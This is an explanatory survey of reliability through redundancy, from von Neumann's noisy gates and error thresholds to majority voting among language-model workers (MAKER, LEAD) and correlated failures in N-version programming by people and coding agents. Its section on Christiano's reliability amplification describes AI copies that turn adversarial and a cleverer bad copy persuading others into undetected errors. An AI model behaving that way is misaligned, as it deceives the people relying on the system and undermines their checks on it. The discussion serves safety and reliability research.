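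The figure of 1/6 comes from the case where signals are barely better than a coin toss. In that case, a three-way vote multiplies the advantage over chance by 1.5, and the gate's own faults multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. The advantage grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*e*) is more than 1, which requires *e* to be below 1/6. This limit is an *error threshold*, meaning that redundancy helps only if the component error rate is below it.

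### From one bit to a whole computation

Voting works because the three copies should all have the same value. A computing gate combines different values, and any wrong input may spoil its output, so the chance of a wrong output can reach *e* + 3*x*. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing gates with majority gates. Each correction also had to make up for the computing gates' errors, and his proof needed a gate error below 0.73% instead of 1/6. To keep errors in the result to 2%, the gates could fail at most 0.41% of the time.

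This construction roughly triples the number of gates for every step in the longest sequence of gates. For a calculation 160 gates deep, that comes to 3¹⁶⁰ gates, which von Neumann said was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. The result also can't be more reliable than the last gate, since no vote comes after it.

His second scheme, *multiplexing*, avoids both problems by carrying every signal on a bundle of *N* wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7% are on, it counts as a 0. Anything in between is a malfunction. *N* gates replace each original gate, and each takes one wire from every input bundle. Another 2*N* gates then push the result back towards all on or all off. Von Neumann shuffled the wires at random before these restoring gates so that wires affected by the same recent fault would not enter the same gate.

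With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a multiplexed operation goes wrong 2.7% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, and about once in six billion times with 10,000. Von Neumann considered a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes, each used every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It needs bundles of 14,000 wires, so 42,000 gates replace each original gate. He called this impractical for the components of his day. But increasing the time between errors a thousandfold, from eight hours to eleven months, takes only about 3,400 more wires per bundle, because the bundle size grows with the logarithm of the number of operations.

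### Exact thresholds

Von Neumann had shown that his own method fails when gates err with probability 1/6, but a different circuit might have tolerated more. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, studied *formulas*, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. He proved that they have some limit below one half, however the gates are chosen and connected. For gates with three inputs, he showed that the limit is 1/3 or lower, which left the range from 1/6 to 1/3 open. In 1991 Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the exact threshold for three-input gates is 1/6.

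Their construction can tolerate far more faults than von Neumann's 0.73% because, as *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains, the computing gates only have to leave the signal somewhat better than chance, and the majority gates then restore it.

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the threshold for formulas whose gates have any odd number of inputs *k*:

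½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (*k* × C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2)),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven. Gates with two inputs needed a different proof. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, showed that the limit for them is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the output is better than chance by some fixed amount, however large the computation. The output may still be wrong quite often.

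For circuits in which one output can go to several gates, the highest tolerable error rate is less settled. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains the best bound Evans and Schulman found for them. A gate with error rate *e* passes on at most (1 − 2*e*)² of the information its inputs carry about an earlier signal. The signal can survive by taking many paths at once, and with three-input gates the number of paths can triple at each layer. But the signal still fades if 3(1 − 2*e*)² is no more than 1, which happens once *e* reaches 21.1%. These results leave open whether reliable computation is possible at error rates between 16.7% and 21.1%.

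The same argument gives a minimum delay. For functions with many inputs, a circuit of three-input gates that fail 5% of the time must be at least 24% deeper than one with perfect gates.

### The cost of correction

Pippenger also worked out how often von Neumann's method has to correct. When *e* is small, a layer of voting roughly squares the error rate, while a layer of computing can triple it. The designer can therefore let the error rise from about *e* to about √*e* before correcting, which takes

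½ log₃(1/*e*)

layers. At one fault in a million, this is only about six layers. A chain of workers with the same error rate, and perfect checks that cost as much as four steps, would do best with 2,000 steps between checks. The difference arises because a perfect verifier recognises a wrong result however far the error has spread, and the chain can then roll back. A vote has no such reference and works only while most copies are still right.

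Near the threshold, error correction takes up almost the whole circuit. If the gates fail 15.7% of the time, one percentage point below the threshold, each layer of computing needs on the order of a hundred layers of voting.

The number of gates also rises. Von Neumann's work and a later paper by Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed that a logarithmic factor of extra gates is enough for every function. Pippenger's *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. This result has limited practical use, because almost all functions have no structure and need enormous circuits even with perfect gates.

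Some useful functions do need the logarithmic factor. One is *parity*, which is whether the number of 1s among *n* inputs is odd. Changing any single input changes the answer, so the circuit must not lose any of them. If *d* gates read an input, they all fail together with probability *e*ᵈ. To make this unlikely for all *n* inputs, *d* has to grow with the logarithm of *n*. Dobrushin and Ortyukov published a proof of the bound in 1977, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a lower bound for the redundancy of reliable networks*, found part of it questionable and replaced that part with new arguments. Gács and Gál (1994) then proved the general version, which is that a circuit needs at least a constant times *s* log *s* gates if there is an input for which changing any one of *s* bits changes the answer.

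A long chain in which every step must be right resembles parity. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound with the same logarithm for chains that sample repeatedly without a verifier. In both cases, going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the redundancy needed per step.

### Why computing is harder than storing or sending

If a noisy line flips 20% of the bits sent through it, a sender using a good code can still get about 28 bits of information through per 100 bits sent, with as few errors as desired. Yet a formula built from three-input gates that each fail 20% of the time cannot compute reliably. Pippenger explains that in communication theory the sender and receiver can encode and decode without errors, whereas a computer has to use faulty gates for encoding and decoding too.

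Storage is more like computation when the equipment that maintains it can fail. Gács (1986) points out that information held anywhere during a computation decays and has to be actively maintained. Even remembering one bit indefinitely requires repeated correction, and Evans and Schulman used this task to find their threshold.

In a chain of AI workers, ordinary disks and networks already store and send files almost perfectly, but the contents of an intact file can still be wrong. Protecting the calculation is harder because nobody can encode the right answer before working it out. Von Neumann's bundles of wires avoid this problem because the gates operate on the encoded signals wire by wire, without decoding them.

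### The quantum threshold theorem

Quantum computers have the same problem today. A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, goes wrong far more often than a transistor. Quantum error correction spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones. The threshold theorem, proved in 1996, states that a quantum computation can be as long and as reliable as desired if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold (*Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) gives a short account). *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding above the threshold "self defeating" because the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct.

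The *distance* of a code is the smallest number of individual errors that can change the stored information without being detected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a flat grid, the guide gives an upper bound of about 10.9% on the threshold. That bound ignores faults in the circuits that check for errors. In simulations that include these faults, *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) found thresholds between 0.5% and 1.1% per gate.

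*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) confirmed experimentally that larger codes can help in practice. Each increase of two in the code's distance divided the logical error rate by 2.14. The largest code had distance 7, used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143% of correction cycles. At that rate, it has about an even chance of running for 485 cycles, or half a millisecond, without an error. If the factor of 2.14 held at larger distances, reducing the rate to one error in a million cycles would require a distance of 27. Since the number of qubits grows with the square of the distance, a single logical qubit would take about 1,500 physical ones.

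The experiment stored information but did not compute with it. Google also tested a simpler type of code up to distance 29 and found that rare events limited the performance of the largest codes. Each event caused many errors at once, and they occurred about once an hour, or once in three billion cycles.

### Applying the theorems to AI workers

The figure of 1/6 applies to gates with three inputs and two possible outputs, when the voter is as unreliable as everything else, so it is not a target for AI workers. If workers return a number, an ordinary program can count the votes with practically no errors, which brings the gate error close to zero. A three-way vote then reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%, and a second round, with nine workers in total, reduces it to 0.23%. Google's experiment has a similar advantage, since a conventional computer works out which errors occurred. Von Neumann's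 problem applies again if a language model has to judge which answers agree. If that model is wrong 5% of the time, more voting cannot bring the error below 5.9%.

The theorems also assume that faults are independent, or at least that each affects only a small part of the system. If all the copies fail together one time in a thousand, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below that rate. Copies of one language model are likely to share many of their mistakes.

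Von Neumann's method starts with a network that would compute the right function if its gates were perfect. In a chain of workers, the equivalent of that network is the division of the task into steps and the instructions for each step. If the refund chain were copied 14,000 times, every copy would have the same omission in its summary.

Finally, a vote requires outputs that a voter can compare. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends the theory to signals with more than two values, but two such signals are still either the same or different. Two correct refund programs may have no lines in common, so a voter that compares their text would not count them as agreeing.

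### Christiano's reliability amplification

In 2016 Paul Christiano raised a version of von Neumann's question for AI systems. He hoped to build a strong system from many copies of a weaker one, each working on part of a problem. If a decision depends on ten copies and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the decision goes wrong about 10% of the time. Using copies of that system to build an even stronger one would make failure very likely. He called the remedy *reliability amplification*, which means using a system that usually works to build one that works much more often.

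Christiano was concerned with copies that turn against their users, so he assumed that a bad copy behaves like an adversary. In his proposal, three copies talk to each other, and each suggests an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system chooses at random among the suggestions with the most votes.

If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad in 0.03% of cases and exactly one is bad in 2.9%. If the system chose at random when one copy was bad, it would pick the bad suggestion a third of the time, leaving the total failure rate at about 1%. The method therefore helps only if good copies can recognise good suggestions better than chance. If they let the bad suggestion through one time in ten, the total failure rate falls to 0.32%.

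Ordinary redundancy relies on correct copies giving the same answer. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. If copies with different good answers cannot agree, no vote can bring the error rate below 1%. The problem is worse on long tasks, because three good copies may each have a different plan, and once the system has taken the first step of one plan, the other two may be unable to continue it. The copies would first have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

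The discussion also takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, and a bad copy that is much cleverer than the others may talk them into a mistake they cannot detect. Reliability amplification therefore makes a system somewhat less capable, so Christiano's approach depends on the gains from combining copies outweighing this loss. He thought this was plausible but was not certain.

His scheme has its own error threshold. Suppose that combining ten copies multiplies the error rate *ε* by ten, and that a perfect vote among three of the resulting systems then reduces it to about 3(10*ε*)², or 300*ε*². Each round lowers the error rate only if *ε* starts below 1/300, and raises it if *ε* starts above that.

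These calculations assume that every question carries the same small risk of error. Voting does harm on questions that most copies get wrong, and Christiano treated these as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

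## Voting on every step in a million-step task

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin used voting to get a language model through more than a million steps without a mistake. They describe the system, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. An ordinary program counts the votes, so the system avoids von Neumann's problem of a faulty voter.

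The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Researchers at Apple had tested reasoning models on the puzzle earlier that year. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models solved small versions perfectly and failed completely beyond about eight disks.

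### One worker per move

MAKER gives every move to a fresh worker. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy that works for any even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The worker returns its move and the resulting position, which both go into the next worker's prompt.

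For each step, several workers each give a move and the new position. Two answers count as the same only if both parts match exactly. The program keeps collecting votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each worker gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for a vote. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains some number *j* of wrong votes and *j* + *k* right ones, so its probability is *p*ʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʲ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror image, which has probability *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever *j* is, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, that is

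1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

A task of *s* moves succeeds only if the right answer wins the vote on every move, so its chance of success is the probability that the right answer wins a single vote, raised to the power *s*.

With a *p* of 0.998 and a lead *k* of 3, the wrong answer wins about eight votes in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, the risk of an error adds up to 0.8%, so the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. With a *k* of 2, it would succeed 1.5% of the time. Without voting, the average run would make its first error after about 500 moves.

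Under a simpler rule, the first answer to reach three votes would win. This would also take about three votes per move, but the whole task would succeed only 92% of the time. Requiring a lead adds very few votes because it matters only when a wrong answer has received a vote.

### Why the lead grows slowly

At a *p* of 0.998, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result 499 times less likely, so the chain can be about 499 times as long for the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the length. It also depends heavily on the workers' accuracy. For a 95% chance of completing the whole task, the formula gives:

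| Right answers per worker | Lead for a million moves | Lead for a billion moves | Average votes per move, for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 75% | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| 55% | 84 | 119 | 840 |

Each vote adds 2*p* − 1 to the right answer's lead on average, so reaching a lead of *k* takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. Workers can vote on a move at the same time, so the extra votes add expense but little delay.

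Giving each worker more moves makes agreement harder. A worker that makes *m* moves in a row gets them all right with probability *p*ᵐ, and wrong lists of moves rarely match each other, so most imperfect answers are wasted. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost rises by a factor of 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹, which grows exponentially with *m*. With a *p* of 0.998 and a lead of three, the cost rises by 2% at ten moves per worker and 22% at a hundred. It is 7.4 times as high at a thousand moves and nearly 500 million times as high at ten thousand.

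The formula is therefore a strong reason to avoid very large pieces, but only a weak reason to cut the task into single moves. It assumes that accuracy per move stays the same, which makes large pieces look better than they are if workers get worse as their context fills up. It also ignores the saving when a worker reads the instructions once for ten moves instead of ten times, which makes large pieces look worse than they are.

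### The run

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves and projected the cost of the full task. Small models without special reasoning training made errors about as rarely as more advanced ones, and the error rate did not rise with the number of disks. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and a lead of three votes. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even with only one call per move.

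They also tested whether errors repeat by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. The two runs had no error in common. If the model made errors on 0.2% of moves and always repeated them, about 20 moves would have gone wrong in both runs. But the test could easily miss rare hard moves. Even with none found in 10,000, up to about 0.03% of moves could be hard, or some 300 in the full puzzle, and any one of them could ruin the run.

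The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the third vote. A simpler rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have produced a perfect solution. One success can't confirm the predicted success rate of 99%, since it would be unsurprising even if the rate were 50%. But the steady decline in undecided moves, over a million separate votes, fits the theory.

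Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Some workers read the list of disks on the last peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Votes had to match on both the move and the new position, and these workers happened to write the position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

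The run took more than three million calls. kenhuangus estimates in *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System* that it cost $3,500, or about a tenth of a cent per call. The post names the wrong model, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Discarding suspect answers

Before counting votes, MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, a step called *red-flagging*. Developers often write a program to repair badly formatted answers instead, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that a worker that gets the format wrong has often started to reason badly about the problem too.

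The data supported this. About one in a thousand answers of up to about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer answers. In one long answer, the worker wrongly concluded that three moves were legal, noted that the instructions allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding both long and malformed answers had more effect on repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when the researchers repaired malformed answers and kept long ones, and it fell when they discarded both.

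Discarding answers increases the number of calls, by 11% if 90% of answers pass the filter. The filter also checks more than the form of an answer. It rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it is a simple verifier built with some knowledge of the puzzle.

### Execution and insight

Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* points out that the puzzle is trivial for a computer and that any introductory student should be able to write the algorithm. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted a task they could make as long as they liked, with a known answer at every step, rather than a solution to the puzzle. They also respond to the objection that most real work tolerates a few errors, saying that some safety-critical systems do not and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems that a looser target would hide.

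Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *insight*, coming up with ideas and plans, from *execution*, carrying them out. MAKER tests only execution, because the prompt supplies the strategy. This makes failures easier to interpret but removes much of what makes engineering and research difficult. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that MAKER requires the boundaries between steps to be specified in advance, whereas in real workflows somebody has to infer them. Meyerson and colleagues say it is an open question whether there are important problems that can't be suitably divided, or for which a suitable division is too hard to find.

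The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting, because every position has one right answer under the strategy and a program can compare answers character by character. For answers that cannot be matched exactly, Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two are equivalent, but this would reintroduce a voter that can make mistakes.

The researchers also tried a more general version on multiplication. Some workers proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the smallest pieces, and others voted on the proposed splits and solutions. With enough votes, the system always multiplied five-digit numbers correctly and got six-digit ones right about 95% of the time. The workers had to find the steps themselves, which is an advance on the puzzle, although multiplication still has one right answer and a well-known method.

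### A shorter puzzle that defeats the vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row has *n* red checkers at one end, *n* blue ones at the other and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two groups by sliding checkers forward or jumping them over the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again supplied the strategy. The table shows the share of 50 runs that reached a correct solution, with voting until one answer led by three:

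| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | One worker per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting failed on puzzles with a few hundred moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Length was not the reason for the failure, since GPT-5.2 did far better with 16 checkers than with 15. Suppose a worker is right 40% of the time on a hard move and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. By MAKER's formula, the right answer wins 23% of the time if winning requires a lead of three votes, and only 2% of the time if it requires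 a lead of ten.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar voting system, assumes that workers are right more than half the time on every step and that their errors are independent. The first assumption fails on the hard moves, and this can go unnoticed when average accuracy is good.

On the hardest moves, o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Such slips are less likely in the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might help. MAKER's filter could also have caught these errors easily, because a program that counts the checkers would reject these boards. Pushkin and Abbé used the voting without the filter, and they doubt whether a filter can catch errors that a model makes with confidence. Their result is therefore strong evidence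 against relying on votes alone, but it doesn't test all of MAKER.

Their own method, LEAD, gives workers slightly longer pieces of the task when a move looks difficult. It first asks for several single-move answers and accepts the move if they all agree. Otherwise, workers predict eight moves at a time, starting from the current position or the one before it. LEAD discards predictions that contradict a move already made, then votes on the next move. This helps because a model may get a hard move right when it starts from an earlier position. On its hardest move with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that move and every time when it started two moves earlier.

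To achieve this improvement, LEAD used 7 million tokens per solution for o4-mini with 13 checkers, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. For GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, unanimous agreement on a wrong move was so common that the researchers had to collect 70 answers per move, and the total rose to 44 million tokens.

### From votes to audits

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) applied voting to another task, computing an MD5 hash, which is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. One model kept track of the calculation over 196 dependent calls. It passed each arithmetic operation to fresh workers and used their majority answer. Together, the model and workers could compute the hash without a calculator. The workers typically erred by reaching the right sum and then subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³², and voting removed most of these errors. As in the Towers of Hanoi, the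 procedure was fixed and every operation had one right answer.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) applies small subtasks and fresh workers to less regular computer work, but without the vote. A manager defines one bounded subtask at a time, and a new worker carries it out. A separate auditor then inspects the resulting files and programs with read-only tools, and the manager uses the auditor's report to choose the next subtask. Nobody has to know the number of steps in advance, and two good solutions can differ. But the formula for a lead of *k* no longer applies, and the chain's reliability again depends on how often the auditor accepts wrong work.

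## Correlated failures in redundant programs and model samples

Voting failed in Checkers Jumping because copies of one model kept making the same mistake on the same move. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which *N* teams of people write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. Every version runs on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. Voting can greatly improve reliability only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

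Some systems already relied on redundant programs. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and disconnected them if they disagreed. In Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red when their results differed. Some advocates expected redundancy to replace much of the usual testing, and one suggested buying program versions by mail order from hobbyists.

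### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program reads radar reflections, checks 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

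Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

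The common faults that the researchers first analysed all involved versions from both universities, so the students' shared background did not explain the result. Many of these faults came from misunderstanding geometry or computer arithmetic. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0° if that point is at one end and 180° if it is between the other two, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

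Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In a questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Compilers and tests may also catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, which would make the faults that survive testing more likely to be shared.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to develop N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They objected that the student programmers had followed no prescribed development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The critics' specifications also prescribed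 more of the design, which left less room for diversity, and the critics had not tested independence statistically. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested independence on 20 versions from four universities and had also rejected it, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, three-version systems built from the 27 programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the systems would have failed on about one input in a million.

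### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how versions can fail together even if their programmers never influence each other. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. If a developer picks two of these programs independently, both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

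chance that both fail = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. Differences in difficulty add the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. They therefore always make joint failures more common than they would be under independence. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

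In the following cases, a single version always fails on 1% of inputs overall:

| How a version's failures are distributed | Two versions both fail | Majority of three fails | Majority of nine fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every input | 0.01% | 0.03% | almost never |
| 10% of the time on 10% of inputs | 0.1% | 0.28% | 0.009% |
| 50% of the time on 2% of inputs | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 80% of the time on 1.25% of inputs | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.23% |

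In the third case, voting does not change the error rate. The hard inputs are 2% of the total, and a majority of three is wrong on half of them, as a single version is, so the error rate is 1% either way. In the last case, voting raises the error rate because most versions are wrong on the hard inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding versions always helps or whether there is a best number. Suppose each version fails 60% of the time on 1% of inputs and 0.4% of the time on the rest. Overall, a single version fails on 1% of inputs, a majority vote of three fails on 0.65%, and a majority vote of nine fails on 0.73%. Three versions are enough to outvote most of the scattered failures, and adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the inputs where each version usually fails.

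Redundant versions are more useful when the system can stop. Suppose the system in the third case runs two versions and stops whenever they disagree. Even if failing versions always give the same wrong output, it delivers a wrong result on only 0.5% of inputs and stops on another 1%, which someone has to resolve. Requiring three versions to agree lowers the wrong results to 0.25% but raises the stops to 1.5%. The Airbus and the Swedish signals used redundancy this way.

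### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulties *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ for each input, then

chance that both fail = (mean of *θ*ᴬ) × (mean of *θ*ᴮ) + covariance of *θ*ᴬ and *θ*ᴮ.

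Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose two methods each produce versions that fail half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, and the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Each version fails on 1% of inputs, but two versions built by different methods never fail together, whereas independent versions would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* therefore concludes that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence.

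A developer can't use the model to determine which methods have this property, and testing can't always determine it either. American aviation rules require failures of critical systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at such levels of reliability.

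In 1997 Les Hatton argued that a developer who can afford several versions of a program should build them even if their failures are correlated, because together they will probably be more reliable than one good version. Knight and Leveson's data support him, since voting reduced failures about seventeenfold. But the gain depends on which faults remain. Suppose each version fails on 0.5% of inputs because of its own scattered mistakes and on another 0.5% because of a mistake that every version shares. Voting then halves the failure rate. If better testing removes the scattered mistakes, each version will fail half as often, but voting will no longer help.

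### Coding agents as programming teams

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents and cite it in support of Hatton's view. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software (including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini), model and programming language (Python, Rust or Pascal). Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening.

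Of the program versions tested, 27 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was again geometric. Two of the conditions concern the smallest circle that contains three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the second circle is much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from several companies' agents, though none of the versions written with Codex failed.

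Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the improvement, however, comes from outvoting one bad version, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. The others averaged 173 failures each. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average and at most 419, so most of them probably contained at least two versions with the same mistake. These results are consistent with about 18 of the 48 versions sharing a mistake. If so, a single version has a 38% chance of making it, and there is a 32% chance that a majority of a group of three will.

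### What reduces correlation, and by how much

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. The models wrote five programs for each combination of language and type of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or one for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, as a developer would before holding a vote.

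To measure the benefit of voting, they calculated what share of the gain expected under independence it actually achieved. If one program succeeds 80% of the time, and independent failures would raise a vote's success rate to 90%, an actual rate of 84% is a share of 0.4. The table shows this share for three programs that have something in common or differ in it:

| What the three programs share or vary | Same | Different |
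|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Five programs did no better than three by this measure, and their share was 0.44 with different models and 0.24 with the same model. The best pairing, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a share of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

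A system can achieve a larger share of the possible gain without being more reliable. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98 for reliability, while the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. No mixture beat the best single model, so a developer should compare a proposed vote with that model rather than the average one.

The independence baseline assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the missing gain reflects differences in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. To limit this effect, the researchers separated ordinary tests from edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Failures coincided even more on the edge cases.

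Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that failures can look more diverse than their causes. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was using totals such as the grid's dimensions, rather than its layout, to determine which values were connected. Counting distinct failure patterns would therefore overestimate how many different approaches the programs represent.

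### The same wrong answer, again and again

When one model answers a question many times, *θ*(*x*) is its chance of getting that question wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, after removing the passage that contained the answers. Although the model had to guess, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time on three of the questions. By contrast, MAKER's repeated puzzle runs had no errors in common, so the correlation between samples depends heavily on the task.

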